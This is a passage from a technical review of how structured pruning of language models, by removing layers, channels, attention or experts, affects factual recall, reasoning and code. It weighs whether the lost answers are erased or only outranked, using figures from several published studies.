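Accuracy on MMLU stayed almost flat as layers were removed, then dropped sharply to the 25% expected from guessing. The drop came after removing 45 to 55% of layers in the Llama-2 family, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Microsoft's small Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. Llama-2-70B could lose more than 30 of its 80 layers before the drop. Brief fine-tuning after the removal shifted this point only slightly. With that fine-tuning, deleting the deepest layers, except for the last one, worked nearly as well as choosing layers by similarity.

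Past the threshold, the fine-tuned models still predicted ordinary web text nearly as well as the originals but scored at about chance on MMLU. A general breakdown in language therefore can't explain their failure. Many recall experiments lack this control.

Gromov and colleagues suggest that shallow layers may hold the knowledge, or that current training methods may make poor use of deep layers. Their experiments don't show which explanation is right. The results could also arise because every later layer works on the output of the early ones, so deleting an early layer disturbs more of the computation. Gromov and colleagues predicted for this reason that deleting shallow layers would do more harm, and the prediction would hold even if every layer stored an equal share of the facts.

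The long plateau followed by a fall to chance also looks more like the failure of something all the questions need than a loss of separate facts. One such need is the ability to turn what the model knows into a choice among four letters. If each layer held its own portion of the facts, accuracy should decline a little with every deletion. In any case, the plateau concerns recognition. The same models got worse with any amount of pruning on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a short scene.

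Shrestha and colleagues deleted one layer at a time from Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, then tested the models on school maths, code writing (HumanEval+) and one-sentence news summaries (XSUM). Some deletions had almost no effect, including those of early layers in Qwen and some deep layers in Llama. Others caused sharp drops in maths or code performance. Summary quality dropped only when the deletion damaged the model's writing in general.

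The sensitive layers differed between models and tasks, which suggests that no single mapping from depth to ability fits them all. Deleting deeper layers caused the most arithmetic failures in Qwen, while deleting middle layers caused the most in Llama. In Qwen, deleting layer 23 sharply increased the number of programs with unbalanced parentheses.

The pruned Qwen and Llama models still wrote mostly intact text near the sharp drops in their maths scores, so bad writing alone does not seem to explain the drops. Removing layer 24 from Mistral had the opposite effect. Its task scores did not fall, but it rambled on after giving a valid answer.

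Shrestha and colleagues tested arithmetic in isolation with 200 questions such as "What is (7 + 5) − 6?", each with a single-digit answer, and checked whether the right digit was the most probable next token. Deleting a layer near the middle of Llama lowered accuracy substantially, even though the model had to produce only one token. Removing a quarter of the layers, before any retraining, lowered average accuracy across three model families from 72.5% to 29%.

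In one example, a pruned model had to find how many eggs 32 chickens lay in a week if each lays six a day. It set up the problem correctly but calculated 32 × 6 as 364, then multiplied 364 by 7 and got 2,448. Both products are wrong, and the right answer is 1,344. Shrestha and colleagues warn that the effects of deleting single layers don't simply add up when several are removed, so single-layer tests can identify possible failures but can't predict the result of a larger cut.

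### Narrowing the feed-forward blocks

If channels act as entries in a table of facts, deleting them should damage knowledge from the start. Martra's sweep of feed-forward widths fits that prediction in Llama-3.2-3B. The blocks were cut in steps of 10%, with no retraining:

| Model | Channels removed | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | none | 56.1% | 26.8% | 9.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10% | 43.3% | 14.2% | 13.1% |
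| Llama-3.2-3B | 60% | 25.9% | 2.3% | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | none | 31.1% | 6.6% | 10.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40% | 26.9% | 2.1% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 60% | 25.5% | 2.1% | 13.7% |

The 10% setting removes only about 7% of the 3B model's weights, but the model keeps just 59% of its margin above chance on MMLU. At the 60% setting, it scores no better than chance. Accuracy shows no plateau like the one Gromov and colleagues found, although they tested different models and their smaller ones also tolerated less pruning. The 1B model is a poor test of how pruning affects knowledge because it started only six points above chance.

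The narrowed models did better on IFEval, which tests whether a response obeys checkable instructions, for example about length or format. Martra calls this a dichotomy between fragile knowledge and robust instruction-following, and suggests that channels with a small spread of weights store facts while those with a large spread do more general processing. Removing the small-spread channels might also act as a kind of regularisation by clearing out spurious patterns.

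The evidence for that is thin. These are base models, which have had no training in following instructions, and the 1B model's gain from 10.4% to 15.2% amounts to about 26 of the test's 541 prompts. Some of the instructions, such as a ban on commas, are easy to satisfy by accident. The fragile group also includes GSM8K, which tests calculation more than memory. Martra's results show that deleting the low-spread channels lowers MMLU scores, but they can't show that those channels hold more facts than other channels.

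A rise on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, was similarly misleading. The 1B model's score rose from 37.7% to 46.6% on the version that spreads credit over several true and false options, but only from 23.4% to 23.8% when it had to pick the one correct answer. Martra attributes the larger rise to scoring, because a damaged model spreads its probability more evenly and the first version rewards that.

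The effect of width pruning on knowledge also depends on the rule for choosing channels. No dichotomy was observable with the three alternatives that Martra rejected, and even with the peak-to-peak rule, a 10% cut more than tripled perplexity on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

### Removing only attention

Deleting whole feed-forward blocks usually lowers benchmark scores much more than deleting whole attention blocks. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) collects figures from two earlier studies. In Siddiqui and colleagues' study, Mistral 7B scored above 60% on MMLU until it lost four feed-forward blocks, when its score fell below 30%. It still scored above 60% after losing 12 attention blocks. In He and colleagues' study, removing eight feed-forward blocks lowered Mistral's average over several tasks from 70.3%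 to 53.4%, while removing eight attention blocks lowered it only to 69.7%. The gap was smaller for a Llama model, whose average fell from 68.2% to 61.9% without the feed-forward blocks and to 68.1% without the attention blocks.

These results agree with the view that feed-forward blocks are the main store of factual knowledge, and with Jin and colleagues' unstructured pruning experiment, in which cutting feed-forward weights hurt recall more than cutting attention weights. But tests like MMLU measure recognition rather than recall. Attention blocks also hold fewer weights than feed-forward blocks in most current models, so the cuts being compared differ in size.

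Liu and Liu (2025), in *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling*, tested recall directly. Their method, HARP, deletes the query and key matrices in the top layers, which a model uses to decide how much each position should take from the others. What remains is a fixed transformation of each position's own vector:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, x W_V W_O.$$

$W_V$ and $W_O$ are the value and output matrices that the layer keeps, and $\alpha$ is one number per layer. Liu and Liu set $\alpha$ without training. Starting from the top layer, they tried values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and kept the one that gave the lowest perplexity.

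They removed this part of attention from eight layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, six of Gemma2-9B and four of Qwen2-7B, which cut between 0.9% and 3.6% of the weights. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after the removal. TriviaQA and Natural Questions measure factual recall, because the versions used, from a standard test package, supply no source passage. BBH is a collection of hard reasoning tasks.

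| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | GSM8K | BBH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.6 → 61.5 | 27.7 → 22.0 | 49.7 → 36.2 | 62.9 → 34.5 | 65.3 → 64.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 69.7 → 66.2 | 28.5 → 26.9 | 36.5 → 23.9 | 58.0 → 40.6 | 62.4 → 61.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 61.2 → 57.6 | 26.6 → 23.3 | 78.3 → 62.2 | 59.9 → 35.6 | 70.3 → 68.1 |
| Gemma2-9B | 71.5 → 67.7 | 31.0 → 28.4 | 68.3 → 30.0 | 70.8 → 53.0 | 70.6 → 70.6 |

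Recall fell less than reasoning in every model and more than recognition. Liu and Liu attribute the gap between TriviaQA and GSM8K to answer length. A TriviaQA answer usually ends within 16 tokens, while a maths solution can take 256, and each token is another chance to make a mistake. If a pruned model had a 1% chance at each token of making an error that ruined the answer, 85% of 16-token answers would avoid such an error, but only 8% of 256-token answers would. Length can't fully explain the gap, because Shrestha and colleagues found arithmetic errors even in single-token answers.

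With the scaling factor $\alpha$ left at 1 in all eight layers, Llama-3.1-8B scored 12.4% on TriviaQA. With the eight searched values it scored 61.5%, with no deleted weights restored. Most of the recall that seemed lost with the attention heads was still in the model, but the wrongly scaled vectors kept it from reaching the output. Any experiment that infers where facts are stored from the damage a deletion causes is open to the same mistake.

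Removing attention from the bottom eight layers of Llama-3.1-8B, without rescaling, reduced MMLU accuracy to 23%, while removing it from the top eight in the same way left accuracy at 59%. Again, this could be because knowledge is stored in the early layers or because changes there disrupt the model more.

Liu and Liu also ran older head-pruning methods for comparison, including two that each removed a seventh of the attention heads in Gemma2-9B, or 3.2% of the weights. FLAP kept MMLU at 67.8%, but TriviaQA fell from 71.5% to 10.0%. Removing the heads with the smallest weights kept TriviaQA at 64.4% and lowered MMLU to 53.6%, so someone choosing between the two by MMLU would pick the model that had lost most of its recall.

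Attention also limits speed on long prompts, because the computation it requires grows with the square of the prompt length. Removing attention from eight layers cut the time Llama-3.1-8B took to process a 65,536-token prompt from 5.45 seconds to 4.54. It also did some harm to reading, as the model's score on questions with long source texts in the prompt fell from 90.5% to 82.6%.

### Depth against width in the same model

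Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From LLMs to LRMs*, made the broadest direct comparison. They pruned two models built on Llama-3.1-8B. They tested the model tuned to follow instructions on seven classification and five generation tasks, and the model tuned to write out long reasoning on five maths, code and science tasks. After each cut they retrained the model on data from its original training, so every score includes some recovery. Four methods deleted layers and two reduced width. The table gives the average share of the original score lost with each group of methods.

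| Share cut | Classification: depth / width | Generation: depth / width | Reasoning: depth / width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% / 13% | 23% / 22% | 44% / 50% |
| 40% | 25% / 31% | 56% / 42% | 85% / 78% |
| 60% | 41% / 44% | 76% / 64% | 94% / 95% |

Ding and colleagues conclude that depth pruning is better for classification and width pruning for generation and reasoning. Width pruning did better on generation at cuts of 40% or more, but on reasoning it did better only at 40%, where both groups of models had already lost more than three-quarters of their scores.

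Averages over so few methods also hide how much the methods differ. The width group consists of two methods, LLM-Pruner (Ma et al.) and SliceGPT, which shortens the vector passed between layers. At a 40% cut, LLM-Pruner lost 57% of its generation score and SliceGPT 27%, while the four depth methods lost between 38% and 64%, so nearly all the advantage of width pruning comes from SliceGPT.

The generation average also mixes abilities that pruning affects differently. It includes two versions of the same coding test, and only one of its five tests, PopQA, mainly measures recall of facts. PopQA asks short questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure. On this test depth pruning did better at every size. Averaging the scores within each group, the depth methods kept 56% of the original score at a 20% cut and 38% at a 40% cut, against 44% and 28% for width. The methods that saved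 the most code were often poor at saving facts:

| Method | What it removes | PopQA, 20% cut | HumanEval, 20% cut | PopQA, 40% cut | HumanEval, 40% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | nothing | 29.4 | 84.2 | 29.4 | 84.2 |
| Shortened-PPL | layers | 21.6 | 42.8 | 13.5 | 18.9 |
| SLEB | layers | 15.7 | 67.8 | 10.3 | 25.4 |
| Shortened-Taylor | layers | 15.3 | 80.6 | 10.9 | 46.2 |
| ShortGPT | layers | 13.2 | 66.8 | 9.4 | 13.7 |
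| LLM-Pruner | heads and channels | 15.2 | 57.3 | 9.6 | 23.9 |
| SliceGPT | vector length | 10.8 | 74.7 | 6.8 | 60.6 |

At the 20% cut, SliceGPT kept 89% of the coding score and 86% of the IFEval score but only 37% of the PopQA score. The split between knowledge and other abilities that Martra considers specific to the peak-to-peak rule therefore also appears with SliceGPT. Shortened-PPL, which deletes the layers whose removal raises perplexity least, kept 51% of the coding score and 73% of the PopQA score. Recall can differ more between two methods that delete whole layers than between the average depth method and the average width method.

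Ding and colleagues also tested methods that keep all the weights but skip parts of the computation for some tokens. These methods don't make the model smaller, so they aren't structured pruning as defined here, but they help separate the effects of storage and computation. SkipGPT kept 78% of the PopQA score while skipping 60% of the per-token computation, whereas no method that removed 60% of the weights kept more than 25%. This suggests that recall depends more on having the weights than on using all of them for each token. However, SkipGPT kept less of the score, 58%, when it skipped only 20% of the computation, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

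Zhang and colleagues provide the clearest view of the damage before any retraining. From one copy of Qwen3-4B they removed nine of the 36 layers, all near the end. In another they kept every layer but shortened the vector passed between them and narrowed the feed-forward blocks. They report cuts of about 25% and 29.5%, but by the model's published dimensions both copies have about 3.1 billion weights, so the comparison is fair. A hybrid copy lost three layers and some width. GPT-5.5 scored the open-ended answers from 1 to 10.

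| Test | Original | Depth-pruned | Width-pruned | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, maths | 88% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 14.1% |
| HumanEval, code | 75–76% | 0% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| General instructions | 6.6 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Question answering | 4.3–4.4 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Summarising | 8.8–8.9 | 1.1 | 7.0 | 6.7 |
| Average of eight tests, out of 100 | 75 | 5.7 | 17.2 | 19.7 |
| Average of four multiple-choice tests | 77% | 45.7% | 51.1% | 60.2% |

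The depth-pruned model averaged 5.7, so it had lost practically all the ability these tests measure. The lowest possible average is 5, because four of the eight tests have a minimum score of 1 out of 10. Smaller cuts also did serious harm. With only four layers removed, the model solved 49% of the GSM8K problems and 2.7% of the HumanEval problems, given one sampled attempt at each.

The width-pruned model was nearly as bad at maths and code, but it could still summarise. After subtracting the scale's minimum of 1 from each score, it kept 77% of the original model's summarising score and 9% of its question-answering score. The difference seems to be between reading and recall, since the text to summarise is in the prompt.

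Zhang and colleagues describe their question set only as "EAGLE-style", after a family of systems that speed up text generation, so it is unclear whether the questions came with passages. *EAGLE-2* (2024) takes its question-answering test from Natural Questions and describes it as a test of world knowledge, with questions such as where the 2015 rugby union world cup took place. *FR-Spec* (2025), which builds on EAGLE-2, has two separate sets of 80 Natural Questions items, one for question answering and one for answering with retrieved documents. If Zhang and colleagues used the first set, as the label suggests, their test was very probably closed-book, with no passages supplied. The original model's low score of 4.3 out of 10 also fits a test of what a small model has memorised.

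Width pruning also did better than depth pruning in Qwen3-8B, where the average fell from about 76 to 5.4 with nine layers removed and to 19.7 with a cut of similar size to the width. The hybrid was less consistent. In the 8B model it scored 69.4% on the multiple-choice tests, against 60.1% for the width-pruned model, but only 4.3 for summaries, against 6.8. Someone choosing between the two for summarising on the basis of multiple-choice accuracy would therefore have picked the worse one.

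## Whether a missing answer is erased or only outranked

A pruned model that answers a question wrongly may have lost the right answer altogether, or it may still give that answer a high probability but give another answer a higher one. Greedy decoding can't distinguish these cases because it outputs only the most probable token at each step. A different decoding rule or a little retraining may be enough to recover an answer that is only outranked, but the model has to relearn the answer if the weights that held it are gone.

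Several researchers think pruning often does the milder damage, known as demotion. Their argument runs as follows:

- The pruned model still picks the right answer from a list of options.
- Without a list, the right answer still ranks near the top of the model's probabilities.
- The right answer often comes back if the model gets several tries.
- So pruning pushed the answer out of first place but did not erase it.

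All three observations could also be true of a model that never learned the fact. A model that knows only that Canberra is a city in Australia might rank it fourth among possible capitals, pick it from a list that also offers Paris, Cairo and Lima, and write it about once in ten tries. The third observation is the weakest evidence, because a language model gives every token some probability above zero, so any answer would turn up in enough samples. "Erased" therefore can't mean that the model could never produce the answer. A useful test has to compare the probability of the right answer with its probability in a model without the knowledge.

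### The same questions before and after pruning

Wen and colleagues used Wanda to set half of Qwen3-8B's weights to zero, then tested the model on TyDiQA, a multilingual question set, using 200 questions in each of nine languages. They chose several languages because a single pruning run harms some much more than others, which produces plenty of errors to study. Accuracy in written answers fell by 1.1 percentage points in English and 21.3 in Swahili.

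Wen and colleagues had the model answer each question in its own words, by greedy decoding, and as a multiple-choice item with four options. They kept the questions that the original model got right both ways. After pruning, the model no longer wrote the right answer but still chose it from the list for 12% of these questions in English, 34% in Russian, 35% in Arabic, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. The overall share hardly changed (27.2% against 26.5%) when the wrong options were spelled more like the right one, so easy wrong options don't explain the result.

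Seeing the right answer in a list helps the model a lot, though. In a separate check, the model had to write its own answer, with or without candidate answers in the prompt. Accuracy was 46.9% with no candidates, 75.8% when the candidates included the right answer, and 42.2% when they were all wrong. Choosing correctly from a list shows that the model can match an offered answer to a question, but not that it can produce the answer itself.

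Wen and colleagues measured the rank of the first token of the right answer. Among the answers that the pruned model could still choose but not write, this token had a median rank of 3.5 in a vocabulary of 151,936. Under greedy decoding, even a drop that small loses the answer. For questions that the original model had already got wrong, the median rank was 17.

That is a clear difference, but the first token can be a poor guide to the whole answer. One of their examples asks when the Azores were discovered. The original model wrote "Around 1427" and the pruned one "the 15th century", while the first token of the correct answer still ranked third. If that token was "Around", its rank is weak evidence that the model retained 1427, because the same word could begin any date. The pruned model's answer is also true, only less precise, since 1427 is in the 15th century. The scoring marked it wrong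 because the output did not contain the accepted answer.

The median of 3.5 also comes from a favourable sample, because it covers only answers that the pruned model still scored above three alternatives. Those answers were likely to have kept a fairly high probability.

### What ten tries bring back

Wen and colleagues compared greedy decoding with ten sampled answers on 100 questions per language, counting a question as reached if any of the ten was right. After pruning, greedy accuracy fell from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the share of questions reached with ten samples fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. With beam search, which extends several probable partial answers at once, the share reached using five beams fell by 2.9 percentage points.

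The pruned model failed 560 of the 900 questions under greedy decoding. Ten samples recovered only 30.2% of these failures, and beam search 20.2%. These low rates are only weak evidence against demotion, because the original model probably couldn't have answered most of the remaining questions either. Ten samples from the original missed 43% of the questions, or about 387, and ten from the pruned model missed about 393, though these totals don't show whether the two models missed the same questions. Comparing each model with its own greedy failures is fairer. Averaged over five runs, sampling recovered 31.4% of the pruned model's failures and 19.5% of the original's, so pruning did create a group of errors that are unusually easy to reverse.

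Sampling recovered 59% of the Swahili failures but only 12% of the Bengali and Telugu ones. Adding one solved example to the prompt also shrank the gap between the original and pruned models more in Swahili, from 23.5 to 5.5 points, than in Bengali, from 10.0 to 7.5. Wen and colleagues accept that some languages may have suffered a real loss, and note that the example may help by showing the expected form of the answer.

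### Small models lose more than rank

Wen and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. To compare multiple-choice and written questions, they divided each drop in accuracy by the accuracy the model had to lose. In the 8- and 14-billion models, multiple-choice accuracy fell by at most 2% while written answers got worse. In the smaller models, multiple-choice accuracy fell at least as much as written accuracy. Those models often could no longer pick the correct answer from the options, so demotion describes their losses poorly.

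Wen and colleagues hypothesise that this happens because a larger model stores the same information in several places, so pruning leaves a weakened copy. Size isn't the only influence, though. Pruning left Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, able to recognise but not write 49.6% of answers, compared with 28.1% for Qwen3-8B.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports a related pattern in unpruned models. As Google's Gemma 3 models get larger, more of their errors concern facts that they store but fail to recall, and fewer concern facts that they never stored. The largest models in the study, such as GPT-5, stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them when answering directly. Pruning may therefore put more stored answers at risk of being outranked in a large model than in a small one, although the study did not test pruning.

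### Why the result does not carry over to layers and facts

One limit of Wen and colleagues' experiment is that every prompt contained a source passage, so it tested reading, although the paper describes the question as whether pruning erases knowledge. A model that had lost every fact about the Azores could still rank the right date highly by finding it in the passage. Ten samples might also be ten different phrases copied from the passage, one of which happens to be right. As earlier sections showed, reading survives pruning better than recall, so answers should be easiest to recover in this setting.

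The other limit is that Wanda is an unstructured method. In *Revisiting the Effectiveness of LLM Pruning for Test-Time Scaling*, Monjur, Nahin and Chhabra (2026) compared unstructured pruning with layer removal in Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B, two models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Setting 10 or 20% of the weights to zero mostly left their scores on hard maths and science questions unchanged, and sometimes raised them. Removing one or two layers, which is only 2.7 to 7% of the weights, lowered the scores substantially. The pattern was similar when unstructured pruning removed equally small shares of the weights. A finding that unstructured pruning only reorders a model's answers is therefore weak evidence about the effect of removing whole layers.

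### Sampling after layers are removed

Zhang and colleagues extend the demotion claim to structured pruning and to whole solutions, which they describe as "demoted, not erased". They sampled repeatedly from the Qwen3-4B model with four of its 36 layers removed, before any retraining, and measured pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of $k$ sampled answers solves. For open-ended tasks, they used the highest of the $k$ scores from the judge model.

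| Test | Pruned, 1 try | Pruned, 8 tries | Pruned, 64 tries | Original, 1 greedy try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school maths | 49.0% | 80.1% | 91.2% | 88.1% |
| MATH500, competition maths | 17.7% | 40.5% | 58.6% | 89.4% |
| HumanEval, code | 2.7% | 8.4% | 20.1% | 75.0% |
| MBPP, code | 6.6% | 20.2% | 35.0% | 80.5% |
| Summarising, out of 10 | 3.36 | 6.91 | 8.88 | 8.86 |
| Question answering, out of 10 | 0.33 | 1.14 | 2.13 | 4.38 |

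Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the pruned model outperformed the original on GSM8K. But the pruned model had 64 tries and the original had one, so the comparison doesn't show that the pruned model kept all of the original's ability. A maths answer also counts as right if the final number is right, so some of the 64 tries may have reached the right number through faulty steps.

The HumanEval row fits the demotion argument much less well. If every problem had the same 2.7% chance of success on each try, the share solved in 64 tries would be

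$$1 - (1 - 0.027)^{64} \approx 0.83.$$

The pruned model actually solved 20.1% of the 164 problems, or about 33. It succeeded on about 13% of its tries on those problems, on average, and never on the other 131. Some shortfall is normal because no model has the same chance on every problem, but this one is very large. The original model solved 123 problems with a single greedy try, and the pruned model solved at most 33 of these. "Demoted" is a fair word for about a fifth of HumanEval. For most of the rest, either the ability is gone or its successes are too rare to find in 64 tries.

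The last two rows of the table are the closest these experiments come to separating reading from recall. Summarization uses a text in the prompt, and the pruned model's best of 64 summaries matched the original's single summary. The question-answering test is very probably closed-book, and the pruned model's best of 64 answers scored less than half of what the original scored with one. This gap may understate the loss, because taking the best of many scores also favors lucky ones. The score of 0.33 for a single try is below the scale's stated minimum of 1, so some unusable answers probably counted as zero.

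More tries also failed to close the gap on a harder test. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) gave a pruned Qwen3-8B up to 32 tries at each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students. With two or more layers removed, the model solved substantially fewer problems than the original at every number of tries. They also varied the temperature, which controls how often sampling strays from the most probable token. The pruned models did best at ordinary temperatures between 0.7 and 1.0, but no temperature restored the lost accuracy.

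### Removing experts, channels and layers

The largest sampling study is Song and Zheng (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*. They pruned models in three different ways without retraining, then sampled 2,048 answers to each maths problem and 512 to each coding problem. From such a pool they estimated pass@k for any smaller $k$. If $c$ of the $n$ answers to a problem are right, the chance that a random batch of $k$ contains at least one right answer is

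$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

If two of ten answers are right, a random batch of three contains a right one with probability 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Pass@k is the average of this probability over all problems. Song and Zheng call it coverage and use its value at the largest budget to estimate how many problems a model can still solve.

Both main models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and GLM-4.7-Flash, use a mixture-of-experts design. Most of their layers contain many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 256 experts in each layer and uses eight per token, plus one that every token passes through. Deleting half the experts nearly halves the size of the model, but the router still sends each token to eight. The table shows the coverage left after halving the number of experts, feed-forward channels or layers, relative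 to the original model and averaged over two maths and two coding tests.

| What was halved | Qwen3.6: coverage kept | Qwen3.6: billions of weights left (used per token) | GLM-4.7: coverage kept | GLM-4.7: billions of weights left (used per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 100.6% | 18.5 (2.94) | 100.4% | 16.1 (3.58) |
| Feed-forward channels | 48.4% | 18.5 (2.38) | 18.8% | 15.8 (2.46) |
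| Layers | 9.4% | 17.8 (1.73) | 5.4% | 14.7 (1.92) |

Removing half the experts made correct answers less likely but erased almost none of them. The two models kept 92.8% and 75.8% of their single-try accuracy and all of their coverage, the share of problems solved in at least one try. On AIME 2026, the pruned Qwen model solved the same 29 of 30 problems as the original. Halving the channels or layers left models of similar size that could no longer solve most of the problems in any of the tries Song and Zheng gave them. This may be because the number of weights used per token stayed almost the same only when they removed experts.

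Qwen3.5-4B, like most of the models discussed so far, has no experts to remove. With either its channels or its layers halved, it failed to solve a single AIME problem in 2,048 tries per problem. A success rate above about 0.15% per try would almost certainly have shown up in that many tries. Song and Zheng note that unseen successes may be rare rather than impossible, but successes that rare would not help a user.

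They also tested whether pruning lowers the success rate on every problem by the same factor. They randomly discarded the original model's correct answers at a fixed rate, chosen so that its average accuracy matched the pruned model's. If pruning had only this effect, Qwen3.6 with 40% of its channels removed should still have solved 92.1% of the AIME problems at least once, but it solved 63.3%. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, it fell 46.9 points short of the prediction. As on HumanEval, pruning almost eliminated success on some problems and left others fairly easy.

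### Lucky answers at large budgets

Coverage can also overstate what a model can do, because a model given many tries can reach some correct answers by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right answer at least once in 2,048 tries on about 87% of the problems. By itself, an AIME coverage of 87% with that many tries is therefore weak evidence that a model can solve the problems.

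Random guessing matters little when half of Qwen3.6's experts are removed, because the pruned model reached 90% of the original's AIME coverage in only 22 tries. After Song and Zheng removed 80% of the experts, the model needed 1,319 tries to reach the same coverage, about 87% of the problems, and random guessing would reach 73% in that many tries. On LiveCodeBench, where a program has to pass tests and guessing rarely works, the same model's coverage fell from 84.6% to 60.6%.

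Results on Minerva, a set of 272 science and maths problems, also suggest that some correct answers are luck. An older Qwen model with half its layers removed answered correctly on 0.56% of its tries but solved 21% of the problems at least once. It solved no LiveCodeBench problems. With 80% of its experts removed, Qwen3.6 solved more Minerva problems than the original, 235 against 226, gaining 23 and losing 14. Some of the gains may be chance hits, and differences in grading also affect the comparison.

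### What the extra tries cost

Even when a pruned model can still produce the right answer, finding it may take more compute than pruning saves. Song and Zheng estimated the total tokens required on AIME by multiplying the number of tries needed to reach 90% of the original model's coverage by the average answer length. The original Qwen3.6 needed 20 tries. With half the experts removed, it needed 22 tries and 1.12 times as many tokens. With 80% removed, the answers were slightly shorter, averaging 4,451 tokens instead of 4,924, but the model needed 1,319 tries and 59.6 times as many tokens, an increase that the smaller model's savings would not offset.

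Pruning can sharply increase the number of tokens a model needs to reach a correct answer before any problem becomes unsolvable. On 14 LiveCodeBench problems that GLM-4.7-Flash had solved on 96.3% of tries, removing 30% of the channels cut the success rate to 29.9%. All 14 remained solvable, but the average answer grew from 436 to 1,873 tokens, so the model used 13.8 times as many tokens per correct answer.

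To use a right answer that appears in only some samples, someone also has to recognise it among the wrong ones. With 75% of its experts removed, Qwen3.6 produced a right answer at least once for 96.7% of the AIME problems, but its most common answer was right for only 66.7%, against 90% for the original model. Code is easier to check because it can be run against tests. A person who asks a chatbot for a date usually has no such check, so a right answer somewhere among ten samples is of little use to them. Wen and colleagues' ten-sample figure has the same limitation because it counts a question as reached if any sample is right.

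### A test with only one token

The strongest evidence for a real loss comes from questions whose answers are too short for errors to build up. Shrestha and colleagues ran a one-digit arithmetic test in which removing a quarter of the layers lowered average accuracy from 72.5% to 29%. They compared only the ten digits, so guessing scores 10%, and the pruned models kept 30% of their original margin above guessing.

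When the answer to a sum is a single digit, a wrong digit can't result from an earlier mistake in the answer, because there is no earlier token. Sampling wouldn't help either, because with only ten possible answers, ten tries will often include the right one even if the model is guessing. The right digit can also never rank lower than tenth. Unlike recalling a trivia answer, arithmetic requires the model to work out the result each time. If the right digit no longer ranks first, the calculation has become unreliable, and finding that digit further down the list adds nothing.

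This test also measures rank, so it doesn't fully settle whether the answer was erased or only outranked. A right digit in second place counts as a failure, the same as one in tenth. Shrestha and colleagues also found that removing single layers near the middle of Llama substantially lowered the probability of the right digit. That drop shows weaker arithmetic, but not how much of the original calculation remained.

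Fine-tuning on answers written by the original model raised the average from 29% to 51.1%, restoring about two-thirds of the margin above guessing. The remaining weights may have kept part of the ability, or the models may have relearned an easy skill from the new examples. Shrestha and colleagues also tested a Llama model that Nvidia had cut to half its layers. Pruning lowered its accuracy from 58% to 13%, and retraining on about 94 billion tokens, followed by further fine-tuning, did not restore it. If the skill had only been outranked, that much training should have brought it back. Shrestha and colleagues treat this model as supporting evidence only, because its pruning and training differed from their own.

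### Forgotten or displaced

In *Do Compressed LLMs Forget Knowledge?*, Hoang, Cho and colleagues (2023) tried to determine whether compression removes knowledge or only displaces it by testing which kind of repair works. They reasoned that if the knowledge is gone, the model needs new trainable weights to relearn it, which they added with LoRA. If the knowledge is only displaced, steering the model through its input should be enough. For this they trained prompts, short sequences of vectors placed before the question, while keeping the model's own weights fixed. They trained both methods on the same 41 million tokens of general text.

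They tested Llama-7B and OPT-6.7B with half their weights set to zero by SparseGPT, which is unstructured pruning, and also with the weights stored at low precision. They concluded that the knowledge was displaced, because prompts did as well as LoRA or better with far fewer trained numbers. The results for the pruned models are less clear than that:

| Pruned model and test | After pruning | Best with LoRA | Best with trained prompts |
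|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B, TriviaQA | 28.9% | 33.3% | 30.9% |
| Llama-7B, WebQuestions | 14.1% | 15.9% | 15.2% |
| Llama-7B, average of nine tests | 57.2% | 57.6% | 57.5% |
| OPT-6.7B, TriviaQA | 17.8% | 18.8% | 19.1% |
| OPT-6.7B, WebQuestions | 9.7% | 10.6% | 12.8% |

On the two tests closest to factual recall, LoRA did better for Llama and prompts did better for OPT. Hoang and colleagues describe all nine tests as multiple choice, but TriviaQA and WebQuestions normally come without options, and the low scores suggest that the models had to supply the answer. Their tables omit the unpruned models, so they don't show what share of the accuracy lost to pruning either repair recovered.

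A prompt of up to 100 vectors, trained on general text, has little room to store trivia answers. If it raises a TriviaQA score by two points, the model probably still held those answers, and the prompt made them easier to reach. LoRA's success is ambiguous, because changing the weights can teach a model new answers as well as make existing ones easier to reach. The gains from prompts are therefore evidence that some knowledge was only outranked, but they are too small to show that most of the missing knowledge was.

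The rescaling experiment by Liu and Liu, described in the previous section, is better evidence that missing answers are only outranked, and it concerns structured pruning. Adjusting one number in each of eight layers restored most of Llama-3.1-8B's TriviaQA score, and eight numbers can't store thousands of trivia answers. But Liu and Liu left the feed-forward blocks intact and removed less than 4% of the weights. A model that has lost a quarter of its layers or channels may have far fewer answers left to recover.

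### Why closed-book evidence is scarce

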